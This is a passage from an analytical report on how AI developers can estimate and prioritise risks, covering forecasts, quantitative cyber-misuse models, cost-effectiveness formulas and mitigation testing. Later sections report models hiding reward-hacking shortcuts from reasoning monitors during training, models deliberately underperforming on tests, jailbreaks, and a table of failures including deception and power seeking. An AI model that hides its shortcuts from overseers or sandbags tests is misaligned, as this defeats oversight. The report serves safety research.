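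Saeri and colleagues also checked their results against forecasting platforms and found agreement "within an order of magnitude". They cite a question from the site Metaculus on whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss. This is weak support, because estimates of 20% and 2% would also count as agreeing by that standard.

Some of the gap comes from who answers. Superforecasters in the tournament gave a 1% chance that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2030, while domain experts gave 9%. Timing also matters, because the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the Delphi panel answered three years later.

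The tournament's results do not yet show which group to believe about catastrophes. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four such measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Steinhardt, in which AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated scores on tests such as MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems. By the second year, the researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters'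 were still too low.

This is a reason to distrust very low risk estimates that depend on slow progress, but it does not show that the higher estimates are right. A forecaster can underestimate AI's future abilities and still judge correctly that people will prevent a disaster. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about climate technology. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The people with the best short-range records did not share any particular view of long-run risk.

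In the tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, so a developer that surveys its own staff could use medians as well as means. It could also tell staff exactly what counts as a catastrophe before asking for estimates.

### SaferAI's calculation

Someone who disagrees with a figure of 21% for weapons and cyberattacks cannot tell where the disagreement lies. It could be about how many people would attack, how often they would succeed, or how much damage they would do. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, estimates these separately. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe the method in six steps:

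1. Choose the scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. In their cyber example there are 560 combinations, so analysts select a few representative ones.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate a baseline for each factor, meaning its value if attackers had no useful AI. Past cases and historical rates help here.
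4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. In practice these are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with a score.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if a given task were the hardest that the AI could reliably complete.
6. Combine the answers into an estimate of total risk, with a range of uncertainty.

For an attack by people, the calculation is:

expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

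Suppose that 100 criminal groups attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. To succeed, a group has to enter the network, spread through it, and lock enough files to force a payment. Without AI, the chances of completing these steps are 20%, 50% and 50%, each assuming that the previous step worked. Multiplying them gives a 5% chance of success. With AI, entry rises to 30% and the final step to 60%, so the chance of success becomes 9%. The other invented figures rise modestly:

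| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Damage per success | $400,000 | $500,000 | 1.25 |
| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $324 million | 3.24 |

AI adds $224 million a year, even though no single factor doubles. Errors multiply in the same way, so if every factor were 50% too high, the total would be about five times too high.

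For this reason the experts give ranges as well as best guesses. A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and repeats the process many times. Analysts call this a Monte Carlo simulation. The ranges can change the answer considerably. For a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as damage, the method takes the mean to be:

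mean = (lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

If the most likely damage is $400,000 but it could be anywhere from $100,000 to $3.5 million, the mean is about $867,000. Multiplying only the most likely values would leave out more than half of that mean.

Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers would notice bad inputs. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check all twelve. The expert objected to the three falsified ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer in one field.

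### Results for cyberattacks

The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of them. The largest relative increase was in amateur phishing, where AI can write personalized messages and gather information about targets. An AI able to complete every task in the two benchmarks would raise the estimates well above the October 2025 level. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios.

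Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. Nine of the 43 people the researchers approached agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while role-playing five different security experts.

In the scenario that both groups estimated, the model's probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts'. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. Once the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's.

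The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason was that the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder the attackers more than help them. The other was that they often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. Cutting off the high end of a range lowers the mean, so the estimate could fall even if AI made no difference.

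Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but they think the results can help with relative judgements such as setting priorities. Using them this way would be safe if the errors were similar in every scenario, but nobody can check this because only one of the nine scenarios has human estimates. If the model underestimated one attack tenfold and another hardly at all, the ranking would be wrong as well as the totals.

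The calculation assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, whatever safeguards the developer has added, which is appropriate for estimating impact before mitigation. The calculation also assumes that potential victims do not improve their defences in response, which could make the estimates too high.

### Risks that do not fit the method

SaferAI's approach works best when identifiable people try to cause a measurable harm through a known series of steps. Murray and colleagues believe that it also suits biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control is harder to fit into the method because it has no baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for bias, or for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as labour market disruption.

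This excludes some of the risks that most worried the Delphi panel. Inequality and unemployment stayed above 10% even with mitigation, as did power centralisation, which seems just as hard to describe as a series of attempts. A developer that trusted only detailed calculations might neglect these risks because it had no number for them.

New kinds of attack are also hard to estimate. If no amateur hackers attack uranium plants today, the baseline is zero, so the analyst cannot say by what factor AI increases it. Experts would have to make up the number of attackers. The scenarios would also omit any form of attack that nobody has imagined.

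The method probably also underestimates risks in which rare, enormous losses make up much of the expected harm. The experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme outcomes separately. A developer comparing scams with pandemics needs to do this, because the comparison depends mainly on the extremes.

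### What incident counts and capability tests can add

Counts of incidents are most useful for frequent harms. A company that records thousands of scam attempts each month can see whether they are becoming more common and what they cost. Even then, the record is incomplete because attackers rarely publish their failures and companies often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations.

Estimating how much harm AI adds requires estimating what would have happened without it. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 cases of people using AI, or trying to, in cyberattacks. Such records show what attackers attempt, but even a large number of them does not necessarily show how much more damage the attackers did because of AI.

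For catastrophes, the absence of incidents is weak evidence that the risk is low. If an event happens at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λ is about 3/n, so ten years without an attack rule out only rates above about 0.3 a year at the usual 95% confidence. The Delphi figure of 21.5% over five years corresponds to a rate of about 0.048 a year. Ruling that out would take about 62 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout. The lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper limit on how common they have been, as Murray and colleagues note, but it is weak evidence of what a future model might make possible.

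Incident data can show that a model of risk is wrong. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays level, the analyst has to revise some of the inputs. One of SaferAI's scenarios predicts many more ransomware attacks per criminal group once AI can complete every task in BountyBench, a benchmark built from real software vulnerabilities. Security companies should be able to see an increase that large, but proving that AI caused it would be harder because attackers' methods and the available AI systems change at the same time.

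Developers can run capability tests before anyone is harmed. Benchmarks are cheap, and the same tasks can be used to compare many systems. But a score measures only ability, so experts still have to guess how that ability would affect the number of attacks or their success. SaferAI had no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people into giving access), so it had to rely on tests of technical skills instead.

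Uplift studies come closer to measuring AI's effect directly, by giving the same task to people with and without AI and comparing the results. They are expensive, and their results soon go out of date as new models appear. Researchers also cannot recruit a state's best hackers for such a study. Even a clear result provides only part of a risk estimate. If AI helped 10% more science students to make a dangerous pathogen in a supervised exercise, someone would still have to estimate how many people would want to make one and whether they could spread it.

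All these tests need to measure the model's full ability to be accurate. Testers may fail to find the instructions that produce its best results, or the model may deliberately do badly. Either problem would make the estimates too low in every scenario that uses the score, and adding more scenarios would not correct the error.

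## What it means to be able to affect a risk today

A developer could know exactly how large each risk is and still not know where to put its next engineer. It also has to know its influence over each risk today:

influence = impact × share of the risk that one more unit of effort would remove

If a month of work would remove 1% of a $100 million risk, the developer's influence over that risk is $1 million per month. If the same month would remove 20% of a $10 million risk, the influence is $2 million per month, so the developer should spend the month on the smaller risk.

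Influence in this sense already includes impact, so the developer should not multiply the two. In this example, multiplying them would score the larger risk 100 × 1 and the smaller one 10 × 2, and the developer would wrongly choose the larger one. Multiplying the two factors in OpenAI's rule makes sense only if "how much we can affect it today" means a share of the risk rather than an amount of harm.

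### Probability, solvability, responsibility and measurement

A harm can be very likely even if the developer can't prevent it. Students will almost certainly use chatbots to cheat, but if one company blocked this, most of them would presumably switch to another company's chatbot. By contrast, the chance that thieves steal a model's weights this year may be only 1%, and a month of security work might halve it. A probability can also be low because of ongoing work. If a filter stops nearly all scams, another engineer would add little, but the scams would return if the company removed the engineer who maintains it.

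People can also influence a risk that they can never eliminate. Nobody will eliminate fraud, but a filter can prevent a lot of it this month. OpenAI says that some of AI's disruptive effects may be unavoidable, but developers might still make them smaller. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) separates how hard a problem is overall from how hard the next step is. It defines "leverage" as the ratio of the progress from the next unit of work to the average progress per unit.

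Suppose it would cost $1 billion to end deception by AI models and $100 million to end leaks of private data. On average, each $1 million would solve 0.1% of the deception problem and 1% of the leaks problem. But if hardly anyone has worked on deception, the next $1 million might solve five times the average, or 0.5%. If engineers have already fixed the obvious leaks, the next $1 million there might solve a twentieth of the average, or 0.05%. The next $1 million would then solve ten times as much of the deception problem as of the leaks problem, even though deception would cost ten times as much to end.

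Being responsible for a harm is different from being able to reduce it. A company can have no good way to reduce a harm it is responsible for, but a lot of influence over one it did not cause, for instance if it can warn a rival about a flaw in the rival's model. Responsibility can be a reason to act, but it does not change how much the next month of work would achieve.

Influence over a risk is easy to confuse with measurable progress on it. A team that runs a scam filter can count blocked messages every day, while a team studying deception may have nothing to count for years. OpenAI describes safety as harder to measure than abilities such as solving maths problems. The funder Open Philanthropy notes that in emerging fields a grant's direct effects may come years later and be hard to trace to any one project, so it does not decide on rough calculations alone. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*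 (Oehlsen, 2024) warns against treating an analysis as true because it is easy to follow.

Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* that a test cannot be used to compare two kinds of success if it recognises one well and the other badly. Suppose that a new filter and a new research project each have a 50% chance of working. The company's annual review passes 95% of the filters that work but only 5% of the research projects that work, and it never passes a failure. A filter that does not pass has about a 5% chance of working, while a research project that does not pass still has a 49% chance. If neither passes, a manager has good grounds to cancel the filter but not the research.

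Some managers would still choose the work with better evidence, out of caution. Côté and Steuwer accept that this is reasonable in a single decision. But a company that always chooses this way will keep passing over the same kinds of work.

### The importance, tractability and neglectedness formula

Developers can rarely estimate influence over a large, unfamiliar risk directly, so it helps to break the estimate into parts. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropic adviser, proposed three of them: how much good it would do to solve a problem (importance), how easy it is to make progress (tractability), and how little work others are doing (neglectedness). The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours later gave each part a unit. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the parts multiply as follows:

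good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The percentage of the problem solved and the percentage increase in resources each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. For a risk, the good done is the reduction in expected harm, so the result is the influence an extra dollar has on that risk.

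MacAskill and colleagues derive the same thing with calculus. Let V be the value of the world, X the share of the problem solved, and W the work done so far. The value of a little more work is:

dV/dW = dV/dX × dX/dW

The term dV/dX is importance. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed measuring neglectedness as 1/W. Dividing dX/dW by 1/W gives tractability, W × dX/dW, which is the progress from a given percentage increase in work.

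Two invented risks show how the parts combine:

| | Voice-cloning fraud | AI attacks on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $500 million | $100 million |
| Current spending by everyone | $50 million | $1 million |
| Harm removed by solving 1% (importance) | $5 million | $1 million |
| Share solved by 1% more spending (tractability) | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cost of 1% more spending (the inverse of neglectedness) | $500,000 | $10,000 |
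| Harm removed per extra dollar | $2 | $10 |

Spending an extra $500,000 to reduce fraud solves 0.2% of the problem and removes $1 million of harm, or $2 of harm per dollar spent. Spending an extra $10,000 to reduce hospital attacks solves 0.1% of the problem and removes $100,000 of harm, or $10 per dollar. The hospital risk is a fifth as large and half as tractable, but it is 50 times more neglected, so the next dollar spent on it removes five times as much harm.

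80,000 Hours would consider a fivefold advantage too small to settle a ranking. It scores each part on a logarithmic scale, on which two points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores. A fivefold advantage is only 1.4 points, and 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident about a ranking only when the difference is at least four points, or a hundredfold. It also doubts that real problems differ by as much as the 10,000-fold gaps its scores sometimes produce, since a very high score may be a mistake.

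### Objections to the formula

Because the middle terms cancel, an error in one of them doesn't change the answer if the developer makes the matching error in the other. Suppose the developer learns that the world spends $2 million on preventing hospital attacks, not $1 million, but still believes that the next $10,000 would solve 0.1% of the problem. That $10,000 is now an increase of only 0.5%, so its estimate of tractability doubles and its estimate of neglectedness halves. The answer is still $10 per dollar, but a developer that corrected only neglectedness would get $5.

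A narrowly defined problem can look much more neglected than it is. Scams in Icelandic, for example, may get no dedicated work, but filters made for other languages probably stop some of them. 80,000 Hours warns against making a problem look more pressing this way, and asks people to use the same definition for every factor. When judging neglectedness, it usually counts only direct work on a problem, and it expects tractability to be lower where indirect work has already tried the promising approaches. This is consistent as long as the tractability estimate accounts for the indirect work.

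A deeper objection is that other people's spending is only one of many factors in what the next dollar achieves. Political opposition, the methods available and the skill of the team matter too, and none has a term of its own. Other people's spending matters mainly because of diminishing returns. If a company pays people to read suspicious conversations and each person reads 1,000 a month however many colleagues they have, returns do not diminish. With ten times as many readers, neglectedness falls to a tenth, but tractability rises tenfold, because a 1% increase in staff now covers ten times as many extra conversations. MacAskill and colleagues find it somewhat counter-intuitive that tractability should rise with the amount of work already done. A developer that judged tractability by general impression would probably leave its estimate unchanged and wrongly conclude that another reader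 was worth less.

People may also neglect a problem because they can do little about it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which contributes to almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide. Few institutes try to prevent its causes, partly because many scientists think this would be very hard. 80,000 Hours therefore treats neglect as a good sign only when others have bad reasons for it, such as not valuing the people who would benefit. If nobody works on a problem, the formula doesn't work, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming every problem already receives at least $1 million, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

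The argument for the formula is that its parts are easier to estimate than the effect of extra money. Few people could say what another $1,000 would do for research on deception, but they can find out roughly how many people work on it and may have some idea of what twice as many would achieve. 80,000 Hours suggests that doubling the resources might remove 10% to 100% of the damage from a problem where progress is easy, and perhaps 1% where it is slow. It considers a direct comparison sensible where there are good data on costs and results. For example, a developer that knows what its scam filters cost and what they stopped can use those figures instead of the formula.

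Even a good estimate applies to a whole area of work, and projects within that area also differ in how well thought out they are and how competent their staff are, as Cotton-Barratt points out. To allow for this, 80,000 Hours adds as many as four points, equivalent to a factor of 100, for how well a person suits the work. For an AI company, the equivalent is mostly access to its own models and training. Thousands of people can study deception in general, but only the company's staff, and anyone they give access to, can change how it trains its models.

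The formula is least reliable where the early work achieves nothing on its own. Côté and Steuwer imagine a farmer with a rock that takes two workers to move. A farmer who judged by the results of hiring one worker would never hire the second. Safety work can be similar. If a monitoring system covers only three of a company's four products, attackers may just switch to the fourth. The company should then evaluate the whole team that could finish the job. If four engineers could complete the monitoring and prevent $12 million of harm, the company should compare that benefit with the best other use of four engineers.

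This works only if the company knows how many engineers are enough. Nobody knows how many people have to change before a social norm does. In China, foot-binding lasted for a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had given it up. An agreement among AI companies to delay risky releases might develop the same way. The companies that joined early would lose customers and achieve little, until one more company made it safe for the rest to join. Nobody could predict the effect of that company joining from the effect of the one before it.

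80,000 Hours thinks that diminishing returns are the norm for whole problems, but that rising returns are more common within organisations. On this view, a philanthropist choosing between global problems can assume diminishing returns more safely than a developer dividing its own staff can.

### When nobody knows how hard the problem is

Uncertainty about a threshold can make the expected returns smooth again. If the rock needs between one and ten workers, and each number is equally likely, every added worker has the same 10% chance of making the difference. Cotton-Barratt applied this idea to research in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*.

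In his simplified model, effort achieves nothing until the total reaches D, the amount that solves the whole problem. Nobody knows D, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test of this ignorance, no range from X to 10X should have more than a 30% chance of containing D.

The simplest way to represent this is to choose a lowest plausible difficulty, L, and a highest, H, and treat every factor of ten between them as equally likely. The chance that a total effort of x is enough is then:

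chance of success = ln(x/L) / ln(H/L)

The natural logarithm, ln, rises by the same amount each time x doubles. Suppose that a reliable test for deception could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. This range covers four factors of ten, so each has a 25% chance of containing D. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years takes 90 more researcher-years and going from 100 to 1,000 takes 900 more, but both raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points.

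The value of one more researcher-year comes from the slope of this curve:

chance that one more unit succeeds = 1 / (x × ln(H/L))

Since L and H are fixed, the chance is proportional to 1/x. In the example, it is 0.11% at 100 researcher-years and 0.011% at 1,000.

Researchers who have reached x without success have learned that D is greater than x. This changes the chance to 1 / (x × ln(H/x)), which is about 0.14% at 100 researcher-years and 0.02% at 1,000. The chance still falls as x grows, but a little more slowly than 1/x. It would rise again very close to H, but only because the model assumes that success is certain by H.

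The estimate depends little on H, the most researcher-years the test could take. Raising H from 100,000 to 100 million would only halve the chance at 100 researcher-years. A developer can therefore be wrong about H by a factor of a thousand and still get a useful answer, as long as it is right about how much work people have done.

But the model requires real ignorance about D. If any test for deception would need 1,000 researcher-years of routine data collection, smaller efforts have no chance of success. If a slow method would certainly work after 100,000 researcher-years, D is unusually likely to be near that figure. In both cases the developer should use what it knows instead of assuming 1/x.

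Whole research fields seem to behave similarly. In another essay, Cotton-Barratt proposes a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields with many different problems, where people solve the easy ones first. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher found that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries rose steadily while resources grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. US approvals of new drugs have followed the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt admits there may be other causes.

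The law is less accurate for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of leading contributors in new fields grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If progress follows a square root, quadrupling the work halves the value of the next unit, whereas with logarithmic returns it falls to a quarter. Safety research on advanced AI is a fairly young field, so the value of additional work may fall more slowly as the field grows than logarithmic returns imply.

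Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, takes x to be all the effort that a problem will receive before people need the solution, including later work by others. Suppose that researchers have spent 100 researcher-years on the deception test without success, and that others will bring the total to 1,000 by the time anyone needs it. An extra year of work now raises the final total to 1,001, so it makes a difference only if D lies between 1,000 and 1,001, which has a probability of about 0.014%. A developer that used today's total as x would get 0.14% and overestimate its influence tenfold.

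This calculation assumes that the extra year does not change how much work others do. If early results attract more researchers, the developer's influence is greater than calculated.

### A risk with no known mitigation

If no test for deception exists yet, it may seem that a developer has no influence over the risk today. But its researchers can still change the probability that there will be a test when people need one:

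influence = chance that a test is possible × chance that the extra year makes the difference × chance that companies use the test × harm that it would prevent

Suppose there is a 50% chance that such a test is possible and an 80% chance that companies would use it. If used, it would prevent a 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people. At $10 million per death, that is $500 billion of expected harm. Multiplying this by the 50% and 80% chances and the 0.014% chance from before makes one researcher-year worth about $29 million. This is more than the $20 million of harm the most useful engineer removed in the earlier scam example, even though the research will almost certainly make no difference.

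If nobody has a promising idea, the next year of work is very unlikely to produce the test by itself. That work still adds to x, but only if it leaves something later researchers can use, such as a method, a data set or a clear record of what failed.

Every number in this calculation is a guess, so a developer could use the same method to justify almost any speculative project. One safeguard is to keep revising the estimated chance that the test is possible. If the total reached 1,000 researcher-years without success, the estimate would fall only from 50% to 40%. That is a small drop for 900 researcher-years of work, so a developer relying on failure alone would be slow to recognize a hopeless project. A small trial can be more informative if it checks a step the whole idea depends on. 80,000 Hours counts this as a further reason to explore new problems, since the first people to work on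 one may discover that it is easier than expected.

### A risk that others may fix

A developer's influence is the difference between what happens with its work and what would happen without it. Suppose a flaw in widely used software lets criminals hijack AI agents, causing $1 million of harm a month for the next year. A patch released today would prevent $12 million of harm. But if another company would otherwise release the same patch in two months, the developer's influence is only $2 million.

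Usually the developer can only guess what others will do. If there is an 80% chance that someone else fixes the flaw in two months and a 20% chance that nobody else fixes it all year, the patch is worth 0.8 × $2 million + 0.2 × $12 million, or $4 million. More than half of that value comes from the less likely case. The likelihood that someone else will fix a problem is therefore a weak reason to ignore it if the harm would be very large when nobody does.

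Research needs the same correction. Cotton-Barratt notes that the average value of research would be the right measure only if work that people skip now could never happen later. Usually someone will do it eventually, so the benefit of doing it now is getting the result sooner. An early result can still be very valuable, particularly if the harm would otherwise happen first. Doing the work now may also free the people who would have done it later, and the developer should then add the value of whatever they do instead.

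80,000 Hours suggests asking whether markets, governments or other people who want to do good are likely to solve the problem. A developer whose AI agent deletes customers' files will lose those customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix the fault, as do rivals whose agents have the same fault. The incentive is much weaker when the victims are not customers, as when a fraudster copies someone's voice.

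Companies can also go wrong if they all reason the same way. If five companies each assume that another will fix the flaw, none of them will, and the 80% estimate will be wrong because they all relied on it. They can avoid this by telling each other what they are working on or by agreeing who will fix the flaw.

### A risk that depends on what the developer builds

Concentration of power does not fit the formula well. OpenAI expects access to artificial general intelligence to determine economic success, but ten more safety researchers there could probably do little to affect who gains power from it. The company could have much more effect through its larger decisions about which abilities to develop, who gets access to them, on what terms, and how soon.

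A developer can estimate its influence over a risk it is increasing by comparing the expected harm under its current plan with the expected harm if it changes course. It then divides the difference by the safety effort that the change would require, which includes delay as well as staff time. A developer that considered only its safety team's work would conclude that it had almost no influence over that risk. OpenAI's rule seems to favour neglecting societal disruption only if "how much we can affect it" excludes the effects of the company's own products.

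The hard part is often telling whether a change would help or do harm. Suppose that a month's delay would reduce expected harm by $30 million if rivals also waited, because governments would have time to prepare, but would increase it by $10 million if a less careful rival took the lead instead. The delay then helps on average if rivals are more than 25% likely to wait. The effect of giving more people access to a powerful model is similarly uncertain. Wider access could keep any one group from dominating, but it would also let more people misuse the model.

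The developer's decisions also affect what its rivals do. If it announces that it will wait only if they do, they may become more likely to wait, which would increase its influence over the risk. The 25% threshold stays the same, but the developer's own choices partly determine the probability it compares with that threshold.

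## How to tell whether a mitigation works

Every estimate of influence includes a guess about how much of a risk the next piece of work would remove. The Delphi panel could only imagine what mitigation would achieve, but a developer that has built a safeguard can test it. The test shows only how the safeguard handles the attempts included in it, so the developer needs to know several other things to work out how the safeguard affects harm in the world.

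### From a test result to a fall in harm

Suppose that a safeguard stops 90% of attempts to use a model for fraud. Of the fraudsters it stops, 40% switch to another company's model and do the same damage there, while the rest give up. After three months, fraudsters find a way around the safeguard. Over a full year, harm falls by:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 13.5%

This invented example assumes that the real attempts resemble those in the test. In general:

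fall in harm = share stopped in the test × coverage × share not displaced × persistence

Coverage is the share of real harm that comes from attempts like the tested ones. Displacement is the share of the prevented harm that moves elsewhere, and persistence is the share of the period that the protection lasts. If a third of the fraud used languages the test left out, and the safeguard did nothing in those languages, harm would fall by only 9%.

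Engineers usually see only the first number in the formula, and in this case that number has the least room to improve. Raising it from 90% to 99% would increase the reduction in harm from 13.5% to 14.9%. Leaving it at 90% but keeping the safeguard effective for six months instead of three would double the 13.5% reduction to 27%.

A safeguard that stops 90% of attempts can also stop far fewer than 90% of attackers, because attackers can try again. Someone who tries ten times, with a 10% chance each time, has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. This may not matter much for fraud, where each blocked message saves a possible victim, but someone seeking instructions for making a pathogen may need to succeed only once.

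Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) evaluates the coverage of the model's misuse safeguards separately from their robustness to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past them. A filter can catch plainly worded requests on every dangerous topic and still miss the same requests inside a piece of fiction.

Displacement is harder to see because it happens on someone else's system. In the example, the developer's records would show fraud falling by 22.5% over the year, because the fraudsters who left would no longer appear in them. Figures from banks or the police would be more informative, though many other things affect them. How much displacement reduces the benefit also depends on how useful the alternatives are. If the other model were only half as useful for fraud, harm would fall by 18% instead of 13.5%. If a free model that anyone can download were just as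 useful, nearly all the fraudsters might switch, and the safeguard would achieve almost nothing until other developers adopted it too.

Protection can lapse when a developer replaces a model, even if no attacker has found a weakness. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI for biological risks, found such a lapse before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how testers switched off the separate programs that screen for biological misuse, to see whether the model itself would refuse requests for help with evading screening. Earlier models had refused, but an early variant of this one rarely did. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. Versions with all the production safeguards had refused throughout, so the screening programs would have made up for the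 lapse. Testing only the complete system would therefore have missed it, as would relying on the previous year's test of the model.

### A training run that hid the problem

After a mitigation is introduced, an attacker may switch to another tool, or a model may continue the unwanted behaviour in ways the test doesn't detect. One such behaviour is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can check that reasoning for signs of shortcuts.

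*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's Gemini 4 Argon report, which describes a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, the frequency of words associated with hacking fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

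If those features track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer that counted words would have reported a large improvement even though the behaviour got worse and became harder to detect.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the pressure made the model stop mentioning them, although Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Google could see the problem only because it had a second measure, taken from the solutions themselves. A measure that training does not reward is therefore a better check than another version of the rewarded measure.

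### Automated researchers and ten measurable failures

A large experiment on AI agents as safety researchers used several checks of this kind. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of misbehaviour to reduce in small open models:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model trained |
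|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
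| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal the user has in mind | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

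For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed:

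share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half of the gap to 100%. The researchers then combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root. A method that closed half the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero, instead of the 25% an ordinary average would give. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

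For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. This check was needed because an agent team tried roughly 150 methods per failure, and the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If 150 methods had no effect, and chance typically moved each score by five percentage points, the best would appear to gain about 13 points. Chen and colleagues also ran the methods on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they still worked. Nearly all results also improved on Petri, a tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

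Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared agents with people on seven of the ten failures. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to pass it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the people.

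The comparison was uneven because the researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from every score. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is indirect and that stronger researchers might have done better. Still, a developer may want such agents because of their cost. Five agents, at $4 an hour each, would reach the best human result for about $130 in model fees, plus the cost of computing power for training. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to how well they did.

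The results are stronger evidence that the improvements carry over to new situations than that they last. The unseen benchmarks and simulated conversations make it less likely that the agents merely learned the tests. But nobody measured harm to real users or checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. For example, training a model to write better code could undo an earlier fix for sycophancy.

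In a smaller study, the agents worked on a model much closer to a commercial product. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is some evidence that a model can help align its successor, at least against failures that have a test.

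### Failures that nobody can yet measure

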